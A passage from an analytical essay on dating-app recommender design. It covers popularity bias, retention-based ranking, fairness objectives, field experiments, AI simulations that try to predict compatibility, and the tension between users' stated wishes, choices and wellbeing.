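| Random | 45% | 242,881 | 35,887 | 43% | 36,089 | 16,316 |

The published version of *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (Çeldir, Cho and Hwang, 2024) concludes that maximising revenue and maximising matches are "not necessarily at odds". This holds for the men shown to women, where the two rankings give nearly the same results, but much less so for the women shown to men. When women are shown to men, the revenue ranking produces 24% more messages than the match ranking but 27% fewer matches, because women accept only about 14% of the messages instead of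 25%. Across both directions, the revenue ranking gives users a fifth fewer matches.

Çeldir attributes the difference between the sexes to how selective popular people are. On this app, popular women were 70% more selective than other women, while popular men were only 19% more selective than other men. A ranking that maximises matches has to avoid showing people who reject nearly everyone, but a company that charges for messages can keep showing them as long as others keep writing to them.

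The study also concludes that some popularity bias raises both revenue and matches. The simulations support this only weakly, because their unbiased platform chooses people at random, and its poor results mostly show that random introductions work badly. A platform could use everything it knows about compatibility and still limit how often it shows any one person. The match ranking itself needed little bias among women, since 52% of the women it showed were popular, compared with 45% of those available.

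Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023) extends its model so that matched users leave and a high match rate attracts new ones. The more the platform can grow this way, the closer its most profitable ranking comes to the one that maximises matches. The paper points out that popularity bias may therefore be mild while an app is young and get worse as it matures.

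### Ranking people to keep them

A subscription app could also rank for retention directly. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, by Kishimoto and colleagues, proposes an algorithm for this called MRet (Matching for Retention). MRet first learns, from each user's profile and history, how the user's chance of staying changes with the number of matches they get. On the Japanese app that supplied the paper's data, the first few matches raised this chance far more than later ones.

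Suppose user x opens the app, and has had m_x matches so far. A candidate y has had m_y, and the two would match with probability r. If the app can show x only one person, MRet looks for the candidate with the largest total gain:

[f(x, m_x + r) − f(x, m_x)] + [f(y, m_y + r) − f(y, m_y)]

The first bracket is the gain for the person who receives the recommendation, and the second is the gain for the person recommended. Dan's app made the same calculation when it chose Cleo over Bea.

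Longer lists are harder, because the value to x of one match depends on who else is on the list. Finding the best order exactly would take far too long on a real platform, so MRet gives every candidate a separate score and sorts by it:

Score(y) = f(x, m_x + A·r)/A + f(y, m_y + r) − f(y, m_y)

A is the total attention x gives the list. If x looks at five places with probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, A is about 2.28. The first term is the probability that x would stay if everyone on the list had the same chance of matching with x as y does, divided by A. The other two terms are y's gain from being listed first. The shortcut has a theoretical justification if each extra match adds less than the one before. In a trial with 20 users on each side, where the researchers could check every possible list, the shortcut did almost exactly as well as the best list.

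Kishimoto and colleagues then simulated a market of 1,000 users on each side. Ranking by the chance of a match produced by far the most matches, but kept hardly any more users than random lists did. MRet kept the most users while producing only about 70% as many matches as that ranking. A merit-based fairness method did worse than MRet because it spread matches without accounting for how many each person needed to stay.

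Another simulation used 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the Japanese app, with predictions for pairs who had never met on it. The retention curves came from 60,000 other records. MRet again kept the most users, but maximising matches came second, and the fairness method and random lists did much worse. Most pairs in these data had almost no chance of matching, and someone who needs a match gains nothing from being shown to people who will never be interested.

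These simulations assume that getting more matches makes people stay. The causation could partly run the other way, since people who are keen on the app probably send more likes and so get more matches. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) tested a simpler retention ranking on real users of Wantedly Visit, a job platform. For four weeks, about 3,000 recruiters saw rankings that boosted candidates who had recently received fewer than three approaches, and a similar number saw the usual rankings. The odds that a candidate would stop using the platform were about 4% lower with the boost, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.128). Recruiters in both groups also saw many of the same candidates, which may have hidden part of any effect.

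### When leaving is a success

Kishimoto and colleagues define a retained user as someone who logged in during February 2025 and again in March. Under this definition, as under Tinder's measure of retention, a couple who meet on the app and then delete it count as a loss.

Users who leave because they found what they came for are an example of positive churn, a term used in the title of a 2019 article on online dating by Dechant, Spann and Becker. The MRet paper cites that article to support the claim that people with too few matches leave, but the MRet paper's own data do not distinguish these people from those who leave because they found a partner.

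This problem also affects who gets matches, because MRet learns whom to help from the same data. Suppose a sixth match makes users who want a serious relationship 2 percentage points less likely to give up on the app, but 5 points more likely to leave with a partner. Their chance of logging in next month falls by 3 points, so MRet would treat the sixth match as harmful and give it to somebody else.

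The problem is much smaller for users without matches. Hardly any of them can be leaving because they met someone on the app, so most who quit are presumably disappointed or have found someone elsewhere. Retention is probably a decent proxy for what users want up to the first few matches, but it becomes a worse one as matches start turning into relationships.

A platform could ask people why they are leaving and count those who leave with a partner as successes. Many wouldn't answer, but even a rough estimate would be better than treating every departure as a loss.

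A platform that optimises retention must also decide whose retention matters most. Kishimoto and colleagues weight men and women equally, but note that a dating company might care more about retaining men because they are often the ones who pay. A company that gave men more weight in its ranking would value a woman's matches partly for their effect on whether men renew.

### Two experiments in spreading attention

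The two dating-app field experiments described next both tried to reduce crowding around a few users. On CoupLink, 0.1% of the women in the region around Tokyo received 4.6% of all recommendations. Sekiya and colleagues found that these women differed from others less in their general attractiveness than in how readily they returned likes. After a match, they exchanged messages only about a third as often as other women. A ranking that maximises matches will favour people who return nearly every like, whether or not they want to talk.

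Sekiya and colleagues therefore discount matches with users who get many of them. They assume that if a woman makes several matches in a day, only one, chosen at random, can develop further. If she expects μ matches a day, each counts as (1 − e^(−μ))/μ of an effective match. A match therefore counts as 0.95 if she expects 0.1 a day, but only 0.32 if she expects three. People don't choose at random, but the formula is a simple way to penalise crowding.

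The new ranking considers every pair in order, from most to least likely to match. It adds each pair unless the man's list is full or the woman has reached her limit of 1.5 expected matches a day. Most women stay well below that limit.

In a simulation using CoupLink's predictions, the new ranking produced 21% fewer matches than the current one, but the number of effective matches was 7% higher. A woman's chance of getting at least one match from a day's recommendations rose from 8.6% to 9.3%, while a man's fell from 4.9% to 4.0%. Whether men are worse off depends on how much their lost matches with overbooked women were worth.

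CoupLink then tested the new ranking on real users from 13 to 26 January 2026. It switched the whole Kanto region, which includes Tokyo, to the new ranking and kept the old one in the regions around Osaka and Nagoya. The researchers compared how outcomes changed in Kanto and in the other regions. Switching a whole region reduces the risk that users with the new ranking affect the results of users with the old one.

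Women in Kanto received about 0.26 more likes a day than they would have if the two areas had changed in the same way. The researchers found no clear change in matches, effective matches or the chance of getting a match, but found weak signs that people sent fewer messages.

The results look better when the top 0.1% of women's daily records are excluded, with effective matches rising by 0.003 per man per day and messaging unchanged. However, the new ranking works by taking attention away from the women who get the most, so excluding them leaves out most of the losses it causes. The experiment also compared only two areas, and a local event during those two weeks could have produced a difference this small. It is fairly good evidence that spreading exposure brought women more likes, but not that it led to more conversations.

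Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching*, got a more encouraging result in Taiwan. They adapted a matching model from economics. In models of this kind, pursuing someone carries a notional penalty that rises when too many others want the same person, which steers some of the demand toward people with attention to spare. They compared their recommender with other algorithms in a large randomised experiment, which National Taiwan University says ran through a dating platform's mobile app. Their recommender reduced inequality, predicted users' behaviour more accurately and led to substantially more matched couples.

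The two experiments may have had different results because they replaced different kinds of algorithms. CoupLink's old ranking already accounted for whether both people would say yes, so moving away from it was bound to lose some expected matches. Chen and colleagues set out to improve on algorithms that recommend a small fraction of users based on popularity and similarity. Such algorithms probably miss many promising pairs, in which case spreading exposure can both help neglected users and increase total matches.

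### Fairness as an aim in itself

So far, the case for spreading exposure has been that it produces better matches or keeps more customers. Kishimoto and colleagues doubt that a platform should want it for any other reason, since users do not reward a company for meeting a fairness target. This may be right as business advice, but users can't see how often an app shows them to others, so they could hardly reward or punish it for how fairly it treats them. Dee may have a legitimate complaint even if she never finds out how the app treated her.

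In *Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets*, Tomita and Yokoyama (2024) borrow their standard of fairness from the theory of how to divide goods. A set of recommendations is envy-free if nobody would expect more matches if given the exposure of someone else on the same side of the market. To get close to this, they maximise Nash social welfare, which is the product of everyone's expected matches instead of the sum.

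A version of their example has three users. Mia always looks at the first man on her list, and half the time she also looks at the second. If she looks at Adam, they will certainly match, and if she looks at Ben, they will match with probability 0.8.

| Mia's list | Adam's expected matches | Ben's expected matches | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam is always first | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
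| Adam and Ben are each first half the time | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.45 |

Putting Adam first every time gives the largest sum of expected matches. But Ben expects only 0.4 matches and would expect 0.8 with Adam's exposure, so he has reason to envy Adam. Taking turns removes the envy and gives the largest product of their expected matches, but gives 0.05 fewer expected matches in total.

The loss of expected matches can be much larger. If Ben's chance of matching with Mia were only 0.1, taking turns would still maximise the product, but Ben would gain only 0.025 expected matches, while Adam would lose 0.25 and Mia 0.225. Multiplication makes the objective sensitive to proportional changes, so a 50% improvement for Ben outweighs a 25% loss for Adam, however small Ben's absolute gain. A platform that maximises the product will also try hard to avoid leaving anyone with no expected matches, because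 a single zero makes the whole product zero, so Dee would do better under this objective than under most others.

On a real platform both sides receive lists, so the algorithm adjusts the women's lists to be fair among men, then the men's lists to be fair among women, and repeats. Tomita and Yokoyama tested it in simulations based on 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating app. It led to the fewest cases of envy on both sides. It produced fewer matches than an algorithm that maximised matches, but about as many as several standard methods.

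Kishimoto and colleagues left this algorithm out of their comparison because it would have taken too long to run, so we don't know how many users it would keep. The algorithm also takes people's preferences as given, including any ethnic preferences. Ben can get his fair share of first places and still have few matches because of other users' prejudices.

### What users suspect

People who get few matches have to guess why. *When the "Matchmaker" Does Not Have Your Interest at Heart* (2024) analyses 7,043 reviews of Tinder and interviews with 30 of its users. Some of these users suspected, as many people do, that Tinder profits from keeping them single, which the researchers call the "conflict of interest" theory. They suspected the app of hiding their profiles, manipulating their matches, and showing them lots of people they would never match with. They also blamed the algorithm for lowering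 their self-esteem, sabotaging potential relationships, encouraging antisocial behaviour, and misrepresenting or marginalising people with certain identities.

The study is good evidence of what these people believed and how the app made them feel. It can't show whether they were right about the algorithm, because users see only their own lists and results.

Much of what they describe could happen without any plan to keep people single. Popularity bias would make an ordinary user's profile hard to find, which would feel to that user like deliberate hiding. The revenue ranking in Çeldir's simulation showed men many women who were unlikely to accept their messages, because men would pay to write to them. This resembles the suspicion about hopeless profiles, but the simulation was of a different app with different prices.

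Evidence of deliberate mismatching would have to show that a company expected two people to suit each other and kept them apart for that reason. The Tinder interviews and the data from CoupLink and the South Korean app contain no such evidence, but they do not rule out deliberate mismatching, because none of these researchers was looking for it.

Some Tinder users try to disrupt the algorithm by behaving in ways that don't reflect what they want. If the app learns from their behavior, this will probably make its suggestions worse.

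## Can an AI tell who will suit whom?

Tinder and CoupLink predict what their users will do on the app, such as whom they will like and whether they will reply. A matchmaker designed to make its users happy has to predict how two strangers will feel about each other after they meet, and perhaps years later, which is harder. How well it can choose partners for people's wellbeing is limited by how accurately it can predict those feelings.

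### Liking, being liked and the particular pair

Suppose three men each go on short dates with the same three women and rate how much they liked each one from 1 to 9. The ratings are invented.

| | Kate | Lena | Maya | His average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Ivan | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Jack | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Her average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The average of all nine ratings is 5. Hugo's ratings average 1 point above that, and the ratings men give Maya average 2 points below it. From these two tendencies alone, we would expect Hugo to give Maya 5 + 1 − 2 = 4. He actually gives her 6, which is 2 points more than the tendencies explain. Psychologists call Hugo's generosity an actor effect, Maya's unpopularity a partner effect, and the extra 2 points a relationship effect.

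Matchmaking depends mostly on the extra points. Suppose a matchmaker has to pair off all six people and wants the highest total for the men's ratings. If the ratings reflected only each man's generosity and each woman's popularity, every way of pairing them would total 15, because each person's effect would count once whoever they were with. With the ratings in the table, the totals range from 13 to 19. The best arrangement pairs Hugo with Maya, Ivan with Kate and Jack with Lena, and to find it a matchmaker has to predict how particular pairs will get on.

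General tendencies are still somewhat useful. A matchmaker could use them to stop introducing a man whom nobody enjoys meeting. But a matchmaker that knew only general tendencies would recommend Kate to all three men, which is another case of popularity bias.

### What a questionnaire predicts about a first date

Dating companies have long claimed to predict which people will get on with each other. When Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) wrote *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Chemistry.com and OkCupid claimed to find people who were especially likely to "click", and eHarmony claimed to predict long-term compatibility. Nobody had vetted these claims scientifically.

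Finkel and four other psychologists had already criticised such claims in a 2012 review, *Online Dating*. The best predictors of whether a relationship lasts are features of the relationship itself, such as closeness and commitment, and these don't exist until two people have met. The psychologists therefore thought that matching strangers in advance was unlikely to explain more than a small part of how their relationships turn out.

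Joel and colleagues tested the more modest claim, about clicking. They recruited 163 undergraduates for speed dating in 2005 and another 187 in 2007. Each student first completed a half-hour questionnaire about their personality, values, wellbeing and what they wanted in a partner, which produced 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second. A week or two later, each student had about twelve four-minute dates with people of the opposite sex, and after each one rated how much they desired the other person.

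The researchers split these ratings into the same three parts as in the table above, then tried to predict each part with random forests, a machine-learning method that combines thousands of decision trees. The method can detect combinations of traits that nobody thought to look for, such as extraverts appealing mainly to people with low self-esteem.

| Part of desire | Share of all the variation in desire | How much of this part the questionnaires explained |
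|---|---|---|
| How much someone desired their dates in general | 12–14% | 5–18% |
| How much their dates desired them in general | 23–26% | 18–27% |
| Desire specific to the pair | 31–36% | −5% to 1% |

In the last column, 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means no better than guessing the average for everybody, and a negative figure means the model did worse than that. Pair-specific desire was the largest part, and the researchers could not predict any of it from the questionnaires. They did better with general desirability, partly because other people agreed with those who called themselves attractive.

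Joel and colleagues also trained models on the 2005 group and tested them on the 2007 group. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.19 for how much people desired others and 0.26 for how much others desired them. For pair-specific desire, the correlations were −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women.

The method itself doesn't seem to be at fault. When the researchers made artificial data in which desire depended on how one person's preferences fitted the other's traits, random forests found the pattern. The random forests also explained 16–29% of pair-specific desire from what people reported right after each date. This second check is weaker evidence because the best predictor was a feeling of chemistry, which is very close to desire.

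Another limit of the study is that the students were all about the same age, so a model could not improve its predictions by accounting for large age gaps. In a more varied group, age, religion and social background would probably help predict who likes whom. Joel and colleagues also suggest that pair-specific desire may consist of a great many tiny effects, which would take many thousands of participants to detect. A large dating app has that many users, but it mostly records likes and messages, and rarely how people felt after a date.

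### What predicts satisfaction in couples

Two people could have an unremarkable first date and still suit each other for life. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 studies from 29 laboratories to find out what is associated with a good relationship. The studies covered 11,196 couples and followed them for 14 months on average.

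People's own views of their relationship explained 45% of the differences in how satisfied they were at the start. The most reliable signs were how committed they thought their partner was, how much they appreciated their partner, how good their sex life was, how happy they thought their partner was, and how much they fought. People's own traits explained 19%, their partner's traits explained 5%, and both sets of traits together explained 21%.

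A matchmaker dealing with strangers can use only their traits, because they have no relationship to describe yet. Nearly all of the 21% came from the person's own traits, such as how satisfied they were with life, whether they were depressed and how secure they felt in close relationships, which they would bring to a relationship with anybody. Adding the partner's traits contributed only 2 percentage points, which suggests that happiness doesn't depend heavily on the right combination of traits.

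This is a reason to be careful with a company's advertising about how happy its couples are. Its couples could be happy because it attracts happy customers, even if it matches none of them well.

Nor could the researchers predict who would grow happier or unhappier over time. No set of measures explained more than 5% of these changes.

The couples in these studies had already chosen each other, so the data leave out most of the pairs who would have been miserable together. Compatibility might matter more among strangers than it seems to here. But a bad relationship can make people depressed, so some of the 19% may have resulted from the relationship itself, and no matchmaker could have known that beforehand. Researchers also know little about the period between a first date and an established relationship, as Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting Romantic Interest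 during Early Relationship Development*.

### A score that helps itself come true

Malysz (2016) explains in *OKCupid* how OkCupid calculated the match percentage it showed its users. Users answered questions about themselves, gave the answers they wanted from a partner, and marked how much each question mattered. A mandatory question was worth 250 points, a somewhat important one 10, and an irrelevant one nothing. The site calculated the share of one user's points that the other user's answers earned, did the same in the other direction, and took the geometric mean of the two shares as the match percentage.

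Christian Rudder, one of OkCupid's founders, reported in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014) that the site's match percentage was "very good at predicting relationships" by the company's internal measures. It correlated with getting replies, having longer conversations and exchanging contact details. But users saw the percentage before they decided whether to write, so perhaps it worked only because they believed it.

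OkCupid took pairs with a true match score of 30% and told some of them it was 90%. According to Malysz, the chance that a user would send a first message rose from 14.2% to 16.9%, and the chance that a first message would lead to a conversation of at least four messages rose from 10% to 17%. Multiplying these figures shows that the false score roughly doubled the overall chance of such a conversation, from 1.4% to 2.9%.

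Pacific Standard's *Can You Make Two People Like Each Other* describes how OkCupid then showed random scores to pairs whose true scores were 30%, 60% or 90%, so that the score they saw was wrong two-thirds of the time. Good matches who were told they were bad ones had fewer conversations. Pairs did best when their true score was high and they were shown that score. The true score seems to have carried some information, then, but Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth."

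That conclusion goes too far, because OkCupid counted messages and did not ask how people felt after meeting. One user commented under Rudder's post that people may give a stranger more of a chance when they trust the site. She had sat through two-hour dates with matches of over 90% who bored her, hoping things would improve.

Still, the experiment shows how a worthless score could look accurate. If OkCupid had labelled its bad matches 30% or 90% at random, the "90%" pairs would have had twice as many conversations, and a chart of scores against conversations would have seemed to prove that the scores worked. A company can easily make this mistake when it checks its predictions against records of users who had already seen them. OkCupid at least tested for this effect, though some users objected to its method.

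Newer matchmakers give people more than a compatibility percentage. Known writes an explanation of why two people could be compatible, and Wavelength's AI voice pitches each candidate. If a percentage alone can double the number of conversations, a personal explanation might have at least as large an effect, whether or not the two people suit each other.

### Simulating the date first

A longer conversation with the user doesn't by itself solve the problem. Known's 30-minute interview takes about as long as the questionnaire from which researchers learned nothing about particular pairs of speed daters. An interview might reveal things that a questionnaire misses, such as someone's sense of humor or how they talk about an ex. Some researchers want to go further and use what people say about themselves to simulate how they would behave together.

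*Love First, Know Later* describes the prototype in which AI personas go on speed dates and an observer model rates each couple. A language model first writes each persona in 300 to 500 words, based on a person's age, interests, self-ratings and preferences. The personas also rate their dates, and one version combines their ratings with the observer's, using weights fitted to the outcomes of real dates.

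For married couples, the researchers added a narrator that puts the two personas under pressure. In one scene, a spouse has a job offer 2,000 miles away and 48 hours to decide. The narrator describes what happens around the couple but never speaks for either of them.

Nobody can simulate years of marriage in full, so the method assumes that a few critical moments decide how a relationship turns out, and that people react to them predictably. From this the paper derives a guarantee. Let ε be the largest gap between how likely a simulated person is to do something and how likely the real person is, and let δ limit how unpredictable people are at critical moments. The error in a couple's compatibility score is then at most

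L₁ε + L₂δ

where L₁ and L₂ are constants. As ε and δ both approach zero, the system ranks everyone's possible partners correctly. It can then find the true stable matching, in which no two people would both rather be with each other than with the partners they have.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Better AI can shrink ε, but δ describes people, and if people are fickle at critical moments, no model can change that. The proof also assumes that the observer would rate a couple correctly if it could watch their real conversations, so only the simulation can go wrong. It does not show how large ε is for any existing model.

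The assumption about critical moments has some support, at least within a single date. In *Enhancing Impression Change Prediction in Speed Dating Simulations Based on Speakers' Personalities* (2025), participants reviewed their conversations from 15-minute speed dates in Japan and recorded every change in their feelings. Only 442 of 15,226 utterances, or about 3%, changed how they felt. This doesn't show whether anyone could have identified those utterances in advance, or whether marriages work the same way.

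The researchers tried the method on speed dates between graduate students at Columbia University. They report 8,378 dates, but this appears to count each date twice, once for each person. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019), which uses the same data, reports 4,184 pairs among 551 people.

| Method, using only information from before the date | AUC |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the two profiles | 0.54 |
| Combined ratings of the simulated date | 0.57 |
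| Observer's rating of the simulated date | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression on the profiles | 0.61 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair who matched than to one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression is a standard statistical formula that a laptop can fit in seconds. The observer scored slightly higher on F1 (0.67 against 0.66) but slightly lower on AUC, although the paper describes its language models as better than the simple methods. The simulation and the formula performed about equally poorly.

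The simulation did worse than the formula on data from 170 married or divorced couples, who had answered 54 questions about matters such as trust, arguments and shared values. Logistic regression got a perfect AUC of 1.00, and the observer got 0.92. The observer also saw the couples' answers, so its score doesn't show that simulating the marriage added anything. Most of the questions are about an existing marriage, so two strangers couldn't answer them.

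Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a more impressive result in *CogniPair*. They built simulated "twins" of all 551 Columbia speed daters and predicted matches with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for another design based on language models. But they compared their system only with other language models, and accuracy is misleading when most dates end without a match. If 80% of dates fail, a program that always predicts failure will be 80% accurate.

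*Cognibit* (2026) used the same speed dates and reports 75.3% accuracy for logistic regression, although the regression had an advantage because its inputs included ratings that people gave after their dates. Cognibit's own compatibility formula became 3 percentage points more accurate when its designers stopped counting similar personalities in a pair's favor.

Language models may be better at judging who is attractive in general than who will appeal to a particular person. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 models rate 12 written profiles, and the models largely agreed on the order. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) gave models the personas of individual men and women and compared their choices with a statistical model of mate preferences. The simulated men gave the most weight to looks, and the simulated women to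 housing, income and education. A matchmaker that relied on such judgments could predict what men typically want, but it would still have to work out why Hugo likes Maya and Ivan doesn't.

### Twins against real conversations

Ye, Chen and colleagues, who also created CogniPair, ran a much stricter test in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026). They used recordings of strangers who had talked by video for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. The researchers chose 355 of these calls, with no person in more than one, and built a twin of each participant from that person's other calls. Each twin was given the person's age, sex, education and personality scores, along with excerpts of their speech. Each pair's twins then met four times, and after each meeting the model rated how much each twin liked the other.

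The table shows how well different predictions correlated with how much the two real people liked each other. A perfect prediction would score 1.

| What the prediction used | Correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.24 |
| The twins' simulated conversations | 0.28 |
| The real conversation, read by the same model | 0.32 |
| Questionnaires and each person's ratings from other calls | 0.33 |
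| Questionnaires, ratings from other calls, and the twins' answers after their simulated conversations | 0.38 |

The model predicted nearly as well from simulated conversations as from the real one, so its main weakness was in judging conversations. Even with everything two people had said to each other, it could predict only roughly whether they liked each other. This is a problem for the guarantee in *Love First, Know Later*, which assumes that the observer judges accurately.

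Knowing how people had got on with others was more useful than simulating their conversation. Combining the two worked best, but the improvement over questionnaires and past ratings alone was small, and its margin of error only just excluded zero. The twins were also poor at identifying which of the two people had liked the other more. Even when given the real conversations, they were right only 53–54% of the time.

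It's unclear how much of this is liking specific to the pair. The simulated conversations contained some information that questionnaires and past ratings lacked. If that information was about the pair, it would be an advance on the speed-dating questionnaires. But each person had only one to three past ratings, so the simulations may just have given a better idea of how likeable each person was in general. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people through many conversations, as in speed dating.

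A twin can be convincing without being accurate. In the CogniPair study, 20 people watched their twins on simulated dates and agreed with 74% of the twins' choices. But when Ye and colleagues trained the newer twins to talk more like their owners, the twins began to repeat whole sentences and their predictions got worse.

The people in the video calls weren't on dates, and most liked each other, giving an average rating of 6 out of 7. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study of real speed dates by Matz and colleagues, in which language models predicted matches from transcripts only modestly well.

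### Are weak predictions good enough?

A weak prediction can still be useful to a matchmaker with many people to choose from. Suppose its predictions correlate at 0.28 with how much a user would like each candidate, and that both the predictions and the liking follow a bell curve. If it picks the candidate with the highest prediction out of 20, the user will like that person more than the typical candidate about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick.

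This estimate probably overstates the twins' performance. Some of their 0.28 correlation must arise because certain people like almost everyone, which doesn't help in choosing between candidates. Some must also come from candidates whom almost everyone likes, and a matchmaker can't introduce them to every user.

Obvious mismatches are easier to avoid. A matchmaker doesn't need a simulation to notice that only one of two people wants children.

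People can also find out a lot by meeting briefly. After four minutes, the speed daters had clear preferences for particular people that half an hour of questions had not revealed. First impressions may not last, but a service could use AI to rule out hopeless matches and then let users have several short calls before anyone pays for an evening out.

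## Should it follow stated wishes, choices or wellbeing?

Even a matchmaker that could predict people's feelings perfectly would have to decide which feelings to aim for. Suppose Nora tells a dating app that she wants a lasting relationship with a man aged 30 to 50. She swipes mostly after 11 at night, and nearly all the men she likes are 30 to 35. When asked after a session, she usually says she feels worse than before.

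| What the app aims at | What it would do for Nora |
|---|---|
| Her stated wishes | Introduce Victor, 44, who also wants a lasting relationship |
| Her choices | Introduce Sean, 32, whom she is most likely to like tonight, although he wants nothing serious |
| Her wellbeing | Perhaps stop showing her profiles at 11 p.m. and suggest a short call with someone at the weekend |

The last row is vague because Nora's answers don't show what makes her feel worse. It could be the men, the lack of replies or the swiping itself. She might also swipe on evenings when she is already lonely, in which case the app may not be the cause.

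Her choices don't contradict her stated wishes, since every man she likes is within her age range. The conflict begins when the app treats her habit as a rule and stops showing her anyone over 35. Warwick Business School's *AI of the beholder*, by Anh Luong, describes how a user may ask for a wide range of ages and still get a narrow one because the app gives more weight to past swipes.

### What people say they want

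Stated wishes are poor guides to attraction. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, Eastwick and Finkel (2008) studied speed-dating students, one of two groups that Joel and colleagues later used to test questionnaires. Before the dates, the men said they cared more about a partner's looks than the women did, and the women said they cared more about earning prospects. Neither difference appeared in whom they wanted, either at the event or during a month of follow-up. Individual students' ideals also didn't predict what attracted them to their dates.

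Eastwick and Finkel suggest two explanations. People may not know what attracts them, and may repeat common theories when asked. They may also answer while calm and fail to imagine how they will feel in the moment. Someone can tell friends they value loyalty and reliability, and soon afterwards fall for someone exciting and unpredictable.

Swipes don't entirely avoid this problem, because people also make them before meeting. According to Medical Xpress' *Do you really know what you want in a partner?* (2011), Eastwick, Finkel and Alice Eagly found that people preferred partners whose written descriptions matched their ideals, but that these ideals no longer mattered once people met in person. A dating profile is closer to a written description than to a meeting.

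A much larger study gave more support to stated wishes. For *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (2024), Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries. People rated a partner 0.19 standard deviations higher when the partner's pattern of 35 traits matched their ideals better by one standard deviation. Part of this effect arises because most people want similar traits, so a partner who has them will please almost anyone. After adjusting for that, the effect was 0.11. The average effect for single traits was only 0.04.

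The effects were about as large for people who had stated their ideals before their relationship began, so people were not simply adjusting their ideals to fit their partners. But both sexes, especially women, underestimated how much looks mattered to them, and women overestimated how much earning potential did.

Age limits may also predict little about a first date. Eastwick and other researchers studied 4,500 blind dates that the matchmaking company Tawkify arranged for people who wanted a long-term partner. Most had given an upper age limit, but it did not affect their actual choices, UC Davis reports. Men and women were both slightly more attracted to younger dates, so Nora's taste for men in their early thirties is not unusual. The researchers did not study whether attraction on a first date led to a relationship.

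These studies all treat stated wishes as predictions of whom someone will like. Nora's wish for a lasting relationship is a goal, and no experiment on attraction could show that she is mistaken about it. Her age limit may be partly a goal too. If she chose 50 because she wants children with a man who will still be fairly young when they grow up, that reason holds even if she might be attracted to a man of 55. A matchmaker should treat "I want children" as a limit on whom it introduces, and "I like tall men" as a weak clue to whom she will like.

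### The self that swipes

The best argument for following choices is that they can reveal tastes people cannot describe. An app also observes far more choices than it could collect answers to questions.

However, choices depend on what people are offered. Suppose the app has shown Nora 160 men aged 30 to 35 and 40 older men, and she has liked 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Younger men received 80% of her likes, but she liked a quarter of each group. An app that counted only likes would wrongly record a preference for younger men, when it had just shown her more of them.

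Her list may also reflect other people's choices. *Dating through the Filters* examines the ethics of collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the preferences of others who behave similarly. If women who swipe like Nora tend to ignore men over 40, the app may stop showing them to her before she has a chance to like any.

Nora may not endorse a choice even when it is entirely her own. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

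Their model divides a user into two selves. After each item, the impulsive self moves on to the next with probability *p*, without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value of *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Each item also costs it *W*, the value of doing something else with the time. The impulsive self can keep the session going after the reflective self has lost interest. On average, the number of items viewed (T) and the total net value to the reflective self (S) are:

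T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the time when it would rather leave. The reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app if S would be negative.

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about posts and videos, but their model can also apply to profiles. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so that Nora stays interested for ten profiles on average. The table shows what happens as the app makes swiping more compulsive.

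| Chance that the impulsive self moves on (p) | Profiles viewed | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

Judging by session lengths, the app seems to be improving until Nora suddenly quits. The company can't easily tell this from real improvement. If better profiles held her interest for an average of 19 views, without her impulsive self playing any part, she would view the same number, but they would be worth 19 to her instead of 1.

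The problem arises in the model even though the company wants only to make its users happy, so removing the incentives to keep people single would not solve it by itself. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that more compulsive content can be better for users, up to a point, if it is also more valuable. Designers shouldn't assume that whatever is fun to swipe on is bad for people.

The model fits dating imperfectly. Most of a profile's value comes after the session, if at all, and one good introduction could make up for many wasted evenings. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. It explains how Nora might swipe for longer than she wants, but it doesn't show that her reflective self would choose Victor over Sean. She may swipe late at night because that is when her children are asleep.

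An app could learn more by asking her the next day whether she still wants to meet each man she liked. The men would benefit too, since some may be waiting for a reply from someone who was only passing the time.

### What wellbeing means

Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well for the person living it.

According to hedonist theories, wellbeing depends only on how pleasant a person's life is. Nora's reports of feeling worse therefore count directly, although a few miserable evenings could be worth it if they led to a happy marriage. A common objection is that these theories imply a blissful relationship is no worse for Nora if her partner is secretly deceiving her.

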